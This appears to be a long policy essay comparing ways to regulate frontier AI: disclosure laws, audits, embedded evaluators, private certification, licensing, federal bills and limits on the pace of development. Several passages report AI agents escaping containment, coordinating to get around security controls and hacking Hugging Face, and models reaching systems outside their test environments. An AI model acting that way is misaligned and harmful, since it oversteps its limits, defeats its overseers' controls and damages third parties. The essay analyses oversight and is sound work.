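California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, through a weapon of mass destruction, an AI system acting criminally without supervision, or a loss of control.

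With each new model, a large developer has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. Every three months, it normally also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Each company writes its own safety framework instead of meeting a level of safety set by law, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to keep the framework vague.

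New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act is still stricter than California's law in some ways. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and large developers must pay its running costs.

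The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Under the code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also have independent evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but both still have to comply with the act.

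| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Code voluntary; fines under the act possible since August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for the safety chapter |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
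| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning $1 million about every eight minutes. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, 1,500 times the Californian maximum for one violation. Bad publicity and the loss of officials' trust may worry a developer more than the American fines, but both depend on somebody discovering the violation.

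### Where disclosure has broken down

SB 53 did not cover one of the first serious incidents after it took effect. AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the hack fell below the reporting threshold. Under the law, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer can be reportable without an injury, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

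The public heard about the hack anyway. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Voluntary disclosure therefore worked better here than the legal duty, although nobody outside the companies can say how many similar cases they have not disclosed. In October the Trump administration's AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

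The threshold is a bad mistake in a law meant to collect evidence early. Officials could learn from near misses, such as a model breaking into another company's computers without hurting anyone. If they hear only about deaths and injuries, they will learn little that they could not get from the news.

California exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law, so customers won't see them. Starting in January 2027, the state will publish only anonymous totals. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and it keeps details of security flaws from criminals. But customers can't use anonymous totals to choose a safer developer, so any response has to come from the state.

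Employees can reveal what their company leaves out of its disclosures, though they may fear retaliation. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the protection to this group. An engineer in another team could still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report that the company had broken the law. That law is less helpful when the danger is serious but legal, which will often be the case because SB 53 lets companies write their own safety rules.

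Supporters of disclosure don't claim that it is enough. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to produce evidence for later policies. They want California to improve its system for assessing models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz (*RTFB*, 2026) thinks the bill would bring the law closer to what it should have been from the beginning.

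### The White House accord and its auditors

An auditor can catch a false or misleading disclosure, but needs access to the evidence and a standard for judging the disclosure. The auditor also has to be free to report bad news, and someone with power over the developer has to respond to it.

Early Californian proposals would have required outside audits, but SB 53 left them out, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large AI companies to have an independent audit every year (ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The audits cover the companies' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), and the bill passed with broad support.

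September's White House accord includes audits. Each of the six signatories promised to set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A separate internal team is to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator is also to assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board is to receive reports from all of them.

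The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
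| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Semafor, a news site, thought the meeting gave the accord more weight, though it still called the agreement nonbinding (Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The deadlines help because on January 1 a reporter can ask each company to name its auditor. But the companies have to hire auditors a month before the internal standards for the controls are due, and there is no deadline for completing an audit. The White House said only that companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

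Basu summed up the accord's terms partly as "police yourselves", although its text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. California could already enforce part of the accord indirectly, by fining a large developer that wrote the commitments into the framework it publishes under SB 53 and then ignored them. A developer could already use this to make its commitments more credible, although the federal government may try to overturn the state law.

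### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outside evaluators already have much better access than the accord requires. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

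OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), and Transluce and Goodfire (which both study how models work inside). Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. OpenAI therefore has more embedded evaluators, while METR seems to have broader access and a stronger right to publish at Anthropic.

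An outside reviewer can find problems that readers of a company's own report could not. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they might pursue goals their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards were good. METR also saw examples left out of the public version, which led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

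In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company attributed this to what it expected of future models, not to METR's findings, so the timing is only weak evidence that the audit changed its position. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but without the evidence readers have to trust METR's judgment, much as they had to trust Anthropic's before the audit.

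Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but METR's position is weaker. A bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, and the bank can't remove the examiner. METR has no legal powers and depends on Anthropic for access. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal that would put independent auditors inside developers by law, which would partly fix this weakness.

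Auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust involving sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more guarded with evaluators, and evaluators who get only guarded answers will miss things, even if they work in the company's offices.

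### Certification and regulatory markets

An auditor reports what it finds and leaves the response to others. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose giving private bodies more authority than that. They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public.

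In a regulatory market, the government sets target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators and requires each AI company to buy the services of one. The private regulators work out how to meet the targets and compete to do so cheaply and well. A company that ignores its private regulator loses its approval, and a private regulator whose clients miss the targets loses its licence. A government agency with a fixed budget may have no reason to invent better tests, but competition gives private regulators one.

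Targets are the weak point of private regulation when it comes to catastrophes. A government can compare private regulators by counting their clients' car crashes every month. For catastrophes that haven't happened, it would have to measure something else, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request during a test. A private regulator could then do well by training its clients to pass that test.

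California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, applied a similar idea but offered developers a reward instead of imposing a requirement. Under the original bill, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a stronger defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Legislators did not pass that version. Two bills in Congress, FRONTIER and MONITOR, would also use private verifiers.

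Suppose a developer expects to pay $30 million in lawsuits over a model, and a certificate would cut this to $15 million. If the certifier requires $12 million of precautions, the developer will choose to take them, because it still saves $3 million overall. No official has to decide which precautions are best. But if another certifier offers the same protection for $1 million of precautions, the developer will choose that one and save $14 million. People harmed by the model would then have a weaker claim in court and little extra safety in return. Under ordinary liability, they could at least argue that the precautions were inadequate.

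The main objection to private certification is that clients prefer lenient verifiers, so verifiers compete for clients by being lenient. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

A verifier can lose more money by refusing a certificate than by granting an undeserved one. Suppose a client pays $10 million a year, and refusing it a certificate would lose the verifier five years of fees, or $50 million. The government has a 5 percent chance of discovering an undeserved certificate, and would then revoke the verifier's licence, which is worth $200 million. Granting an undeserved certificate therefore costs the verifier $10 million on average, while refusing it costs $50 million, so the verifier approves the client. The government would have to catch more than a quarter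 of undeserved certificates to change that. If the client could not choose its verifier, refusing would lose the verifier nothing, and a 5 percent chance of discovery would be enough.

Hadfield and Clark rely mainly on government oversight of the private regulators, including the threat to revoke their licences. This gives the government fewer organisations to watch, but it still needs officials who can recognise a bad safety assessment, because an agency that can't tell whether a model is safe will have some trouble judging whether a verifier was right to approve it.

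How a government pays verifiers also matters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a regulatory market in which companies and private regulators adjust their behaviour to each other. In the model, paying regulators only when they caught unsafe conduct worked badly. Companies learned to behave safely when regulators watched closely, which left the regulators with nothing to catch and no reason to invest in better methods. It worked better to pay regulators all the time, except when the government found that they had missed unsafe conduct they should have caught. That again requires the government to do some checking of its own.

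### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in India tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. The state of Gujarat had long required many factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with that regulator for two years. They randomly assigned 233 factories to a new audit system and left 240 under the old one.

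Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements soon after their visits. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limits. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some firms audited factories under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring better people.

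Factories under the new system then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. An honest report put those factories at the greatest risk, because the regulator could close a plant and tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors as policy.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together. A government that adopted only random assignment might get a much smaller improvement. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that, in the same project, more than doubling government inspections at a random set of factories barely improved compliance. The extra visits went to ordinary factories, while the regulator had already been using its own judgment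 to find the worst ones.

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system, so the same lesson about incentives applies. AI auditors may care more about their reputation than a small engineering firm in Gujarat did, particularly a nonprofit such as METR, whose influence depends on people believing it. But the accord doesn't require anyone to hire METR, so a developer can look for a more lenient auditor.

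The rest of the Gujarat scheme is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had written limits for each pollutant, and a second team could check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. There is no agreed limit for how deceptive a model may be, and two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate. Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that few organisations can do this work. Developers will also object to letting an auditor they did not choose see secrets worth billions. Some of the people who understand the subject best move between the developers and the groups that scrutinise them. One person who helped write *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one who advised on it has joined OpenAI.

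A government could still copy the parts of Gujarat's audit system that suit AI. It could keep a short list of qualified auditors, assign one to each developer, rotate them every few years, and pay them from a common fund that developers finance. Officials would not have to repeat every test. Auditors in Gujarat became more honest when outsiders repeated only a sample, and even a small agency could rerun a few tests on each new model. New York would need to change the least, because it will already be collecting money from large developers for its oversight office. The harder requirement is a regulator with the power to shut companies down, which is what made Gujarat's factories clean up.

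## Licensing and the power to stop a model

Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that polluted too much, and a government could take similar power over AI models. Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until officials approve it. Under a binding standard, a developer can release a model without approval but pays a penalty if the model is less safe than the law requires. An emergency power lets officials order a model offline once they conclude it is dangerous.

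These powers differ most when officials do nothing. A model that needs a licence stays off the market if nobody reviews the application, but a model subject only to a standard or an emergency power goes on sale.

Suppose a new model would earn $200 million a week, and a thorough safety study would cost $50 million. If a standard requires the study but the fine for skipping it is $1 million, the developer saves money by skipping it, even if it is certain to be caught. If the developer can't get a licence to release the model without the study, every week of delay costs it $200 million, so it would lose more from two days of delay than from paying for the study.

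The effect of an emergency power depends on how likely officials are to use it. If the study would cut the chance of a ten-week shutdown from 5 percent to 1 percent, it would save the developer $80 million on average, and the developer would pay for it. But if officials were so short of staff that the chance was already only 1 percent, the study could save at most $20 million.

Licensing gives the strongest incentive in this example, but it costs the most when a model is harmless. A ten-week review would delay $2 billion in sales and leave customers without the model for that time, even if it was safe.

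### What drug approval gets companies to do

The usual model for licensing AI is drug approval. Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then on a few dozen people, and finally on hundreds or thousands. The FDA can halt a trial that looks dangerous, and its own scientists examine the results before it decides whether to approve the drug.

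An approval requirement gives a company a reason to look for evidence about its own product, whereas under most other rules a company can benefit from not knowing. For example, a drug company that avoids studying its drug has no evidence to submit for approval, so it cannot sell the drug.

A drug company seeking approval also has to hand over results it would rather keep to itself. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared 74 FDA-registered trials with what medical journals later published. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. These trials mainly tested whether the drugs worked, not whether they were safe, but AI developers have the same reasons to be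 selective about what they publish.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) call this combination of compulsory experiments and government permission "approval regulation". They argue that a simple copy of it would work badly for advanced AI.

One difficulty with licensing is defining the product. A pharmacy sells the same pill that was tested in the trial, but a developer can retrain a model after approval, connect it to new tools or run many copies together. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents coordinated to get around security controls, according to a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Testing one agent alone might not have revealed that coordination.

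Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. Reviewers of a heart drug know roughly which side effects to look for, and can compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. But nobody has a complete list of what an advanced model might do wrong, or knows how likely each failure is. Many organisations also share responsibility for an AI system. One company trains the model, another adapts it and a third runs it, so it isn't obvious which should apply for the licence.

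Finally, a model could harm people who have never used it, whereas a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. A model could also cause harm before release if it escaped from its developer's computers during testing, and a licence to sell would come too late to prevent that.

Defining the product seems the easiest problem to manage, because officials could require a new application after any major change. Uncertainty about harms is more serious. If officials don't know what a safe model looks like, they will either approve whatever developers submit or refuse applications more or less arbitrarily. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of licensing but recommend that governments first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods, which is one more reason to adopt reporting rules early.

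### Approving the dangerous and blocking the harmless

A licensing authority can mistakenly approve a dangerous product or block a harmless one, and the first mistake is easier to see. The victims of a bad drug can be identified, and their families know whom to blame. When the FDA wrongly holds back a good drug, some patients die who would have lived, but nobody can say which ones. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he could not find any case in which Congress had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug.

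Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits of $1 billion, and a disaster would cost $50 billion. Officials should approve the model if the chance of disaster is below 2 percent. If fear of blame leads them to give a disaster three times too much weight, they will block any model with a chance of disaster above about 0.7 percent. They will approve models with a chance of up to 6 percent if they instead give three times too much weight to complaints about blocked models.

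Drug regulators are mostly biased towards caution, though this can change. In the 1980s AIDS activists made the victims of delay very visible, and the FDA sped up its reviews. With AI the bias could easily go the other way, because a developer that can't sell its model has lobbyists and impatient customers to press for approval, and before a disaster there are no victims to argue for caution.

The cybersecurity experts who protested when Fable went offline could do so because it had already been on sale for a few days. If officials had refused to license it, few people outside Anthropic would have known what they were missing. An authority that blocks models before release is therefore less likely to be challenged for being too cautious than one that withdraws them afterwards.

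Officials could also approve a model in stages. They could license it first for a few thousand trusted users, or for all uses except biology, and widen the licence as evidence came in. Drug trials work in much the same way. Staged approval reduces the harm from both approving a dangerous model and refusing a safe one, but only for dangers that show up in limited use.

### Three bills in Congress

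According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious federal bills on advanced AI by early December 2026. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone evaluate the most advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
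| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the developers |
| What is binding | Developers need approval before release | No federal safety standards | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Who can block a model | The regulator, by refusing approval | The government, if the model is dangerous | The Commerce Secretary |
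| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing system. Schiff announced it on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted a law to require them everywhere.

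The FRONTIER Act relies more on scrutiny than on standards. Its July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and gave more duties to developers that spent more on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Since the revised bill sets no federal level of safety, a developer's main concerns would be what the verifiers found and whether the government would use its power to block the model.

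Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE draft the strongest, although MONITOR is the one that requires a licence. Their reasoning makes sense, because a licence is only as reliable as the test it depends on. Under SAFE, government staff would test models before developers used them, even internally. This would address the danger of internal use, which Carpenter and Ezell's comparison with drugs leaves out. MONITOR relies on private verifiers, whose incentive to please their clients could weaken the whole system.

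The comparison could change if the regulator is short of staff. Under MONITOR, a backlog would keep models off the market, and developers would lobby Congress to give the agency more money or less power. Under SAFE, a model is stopped only if the secretary decides to block it, so some models might get through during a backlog.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly finds that OpenAI's plan to require tests before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. It also notes that with only about five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. That supports the SAFE approach, provided Congress pays for the testers, because CAISI's present budget would not fund much testing.

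#### Liability and penalties

SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Hashim and colleagues describe no comparable terms in the other two bills. This liability would help where the safety standards missed a danger, since a developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had passed the tests. But it would not solve the problem of losses larger than the company could pay.

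The sponsors also promise civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The size of those penalties matters. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June, would have set a penalty of $1 million per violation (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A company earning $200 million a week from a model would make that back in about 50 minutes.

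#### State laws

The June draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought this clause made it worse than no law. On July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its core as the first FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version overrode less state law. In September, Senate negotiators were still working on a bill that would let the federal government block models and would also override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

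None of the December bills overrides stronger state laws. Jacobs calls her proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". This protects California and New York from a weak federal law and lets states keep trying out rules that Congress might later copy. But developers could face several overlapping sets of rules. Representative Scott Peters supported the July bill partly because it offered uniform standards instead of fifty different ones, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office. Many developers want a uniform standard from Congress more than anything else, so sponsors who leave it out have less to offer them in return for tougher rules.

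#### When the rules would start

Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. But the EU's AI Office needed about two years to hire its planned staff, and a regulator that had to start testing next month would test badly. The July FRONTIER bill gave officials 180 days to write some of its rules, which is faster but leaves little time to work out standards that don't yet exist.

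The emergency orders are meant to cover the gap. In July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, House members had already proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The Fable case showed that officials can already stop a model, but Bullock objects to using powers that Congress wrote for other purposes and that give the company too little chance to defend itself. A specific law could set out what officials have to show, how long an order lasts and who hears the appeal. Developers would then know what to avoid, so the threat of an order would be fairer and a better incentive.

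Once a model's weights are public, no emergency order can recall it. Regulators can effectively block such a model only before its release, which is the strongest practical argument for requiring a licence for open-weight models even if other models only have to meet a standard.

These bills are unlikely to become law in their present form. Any bill that has not passed when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. SAFE is the only one with a Republican sponsor, though Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte about her bill.

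### Slowing development by law

A licence covers one model at a time, but some people want the law to control how quickly more capable models arrive, which they call pacing the frontier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a country or worldwide. Supporters argue that tests, safeguards and laws take time, and that there is less time when AI helps to build its own successors. Gan's model of the race also supports a slower common pace.

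Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside developers, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei thinks developers need to slow down, but he opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and the world would lose the benefits. A developer with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

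Such a wait would have the most effect when development is fastest. Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every 180 days, and a 75-day wait delays the next one by the full 75 days. The developer would then produce about four such models in three years instead of six. If AI had shortened the cycle to 60 days, the same wait would cut the number from about 18 to 8. These reductions are upper limits, because the developer could continue research with its older models during the wait.

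The wait would also give developers less reason to rush. A developer gains less from building the strongest model first if it can't immediately use that model to extend its lead, and in the two-firm example, the temptation to rush disappeared once rushing gave only a small advantage. But if officials have to decide what counts as "much stronger", a developer could release a series of small improvements and argue that none of them qualified.

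A California bill, SB 27, avoids that argument. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), for a set period after each change to a model's weights, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate research on advanced AI. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for research and development. Both limits would begin on April 1, 2027.

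Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's co-sponsors and strongly support it. As they describe the clock, a developer that retrained a model to fix a safety flaw would have to start waiting again, which would give it a reason to leave minor flaws alone. Exempting safety fixes would help, but developers would then claim the exemption for as many changes as possible. The cap on computing power seems easier to enforce, since an inspector can measure how a data centre divides its work. It would also let developers use the rest of their computing power for paying customers.

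The SAFE draft gives the regulator more discretion. CAISI could require developers to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs, and to maintain a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be much easier to check than limits on capabilities, which developers themselves can't predict well. Better measurement would help with both kinds of limit. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a separate bill, would have CAISI track how far AI is developing its own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

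Developers could also agree to slow down without a law. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on them to negotiate a common pace that outsiders could verify. It said this might be quicker than government action but was no substitute for it. However, each company would be tempted to break the agreement to get ahead, and competitors that agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. A statute would bind all of them and remove the antitrust risk.

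Slowing American developers might let Chinese ones catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that China would slow down too, because its companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. This is partly right, since whatever they copy would arrive later, but Chinese companies' own research would continue at full speed, so the gap would probably still narrow. How much that matters depends on how large the lead is and how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from copying.

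### Regulatory capture

The more power a regulator has over which models reach the market, the more a company gains by influencing it. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the regulated industry. One form is rules that established companies can afford to follow but newcomers can't.

Suppose a licence costs $50 million a year in tests and paperwork. A developer with revenue of $50 billion spends a thousandth of it on the licence, while a startup with revenue of $100 million spends half. If the cost keeps out a rival that would have taken 1 percent of the large developer's sales, the rule protects $500 million of those sales, ten times the cost of the licence. The large developer therefore has a reason to support the rule even if the tests don't improve safety.

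Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), in the journal *AI & Society*, argues that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to capture. The claim is plausible because developers know far more than officials about their own models, few independent experts can check what developers say, and nobody has settled what a safe model is. A company that helps write the standard can make that standard match its existing practices, which is Callander's worry about early entrants.

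David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion has some basis, since OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models a few years ago, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and it was the leading company at the time. But a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be right, so the company's motive is weak evidence against the rule. It is more important to ask whether a different rule could provide the same safety with less burden on newcomers.

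Other critics accuse Anthropic of nearly the opposite. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said it would make developers test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and keep strong security (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). But Hashim, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), found the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. A weak law could also use up the political will to pass a stronger one.

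The October draft is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had said in public. In June, Amodei had called for mandatory tests and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that transparency alone was no longer enough. The November plan went further still. The company may have meant the draft as something this Congress might pass, but legislators would be wise to judge a developer by the bill text it circulates privately rather than by its essays.

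Weak rules are probably the greater danger. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none. CSIS notes that strict state bills have failed, while bills that mirrored what developers already did have passed. This could reflect capture, or legislators may have sensibly started with what they knew was feasible.

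In *AI doesn't need a regulator, it needs a referee*, Representative Sam Liccardo proposes that CAISI identify the industry's best safety practices for each kind of risk, and that models that meet them be protected from liability under state law for that risk. CAISI would raise the standard as developers improved. This would avoid fixed standards that soon go out of date, and reward the companies that keep up. But the standard would not rise if no developer improved, and by SaferAI's ratings the industry's best practices are not yet good enough. People harmed by an approved model would also lose their claims under state law.

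The most common reply to the fear of capture is to exempt small companies. Obernolte's office says the July FRONTIER bill would spare smaller firms by covering only those that spend heavily on AI research. SB 27's limits would apply only to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the past year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Thresholds like these largely resolve the complaint about startups, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can afford a safety team. But they also give a company just below the threshold a reason to stay there, and they don't stop large developers from shaping the standard that applies to them.

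Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons would help with that. If it approved one company's model and refused another's, outsiders could compare the decisions and a court could ask for an explanation. The regulator would have to leave out details that could help criminals, and companies will want it to leave out much more. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk. Officials could protect those secrets and still publish which tests a model took, its results and why they were good enough.

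Officials may also go easy on a company they hope to work for. Many governments make senior staff wait a year or two before joining an industry they regulated. For AI, a long wait would make it harder to recruit staff, because most people who can judge an advanced model have worked for a developer or could earn far more at one. CAISI already has trouble keeping its leaders. A narrower rule might be enough, one that bars officials from decisions about a former employer and from taking a job with any company whose model they reviewed in the past year.

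## Subsidies, prizes and government purchasing

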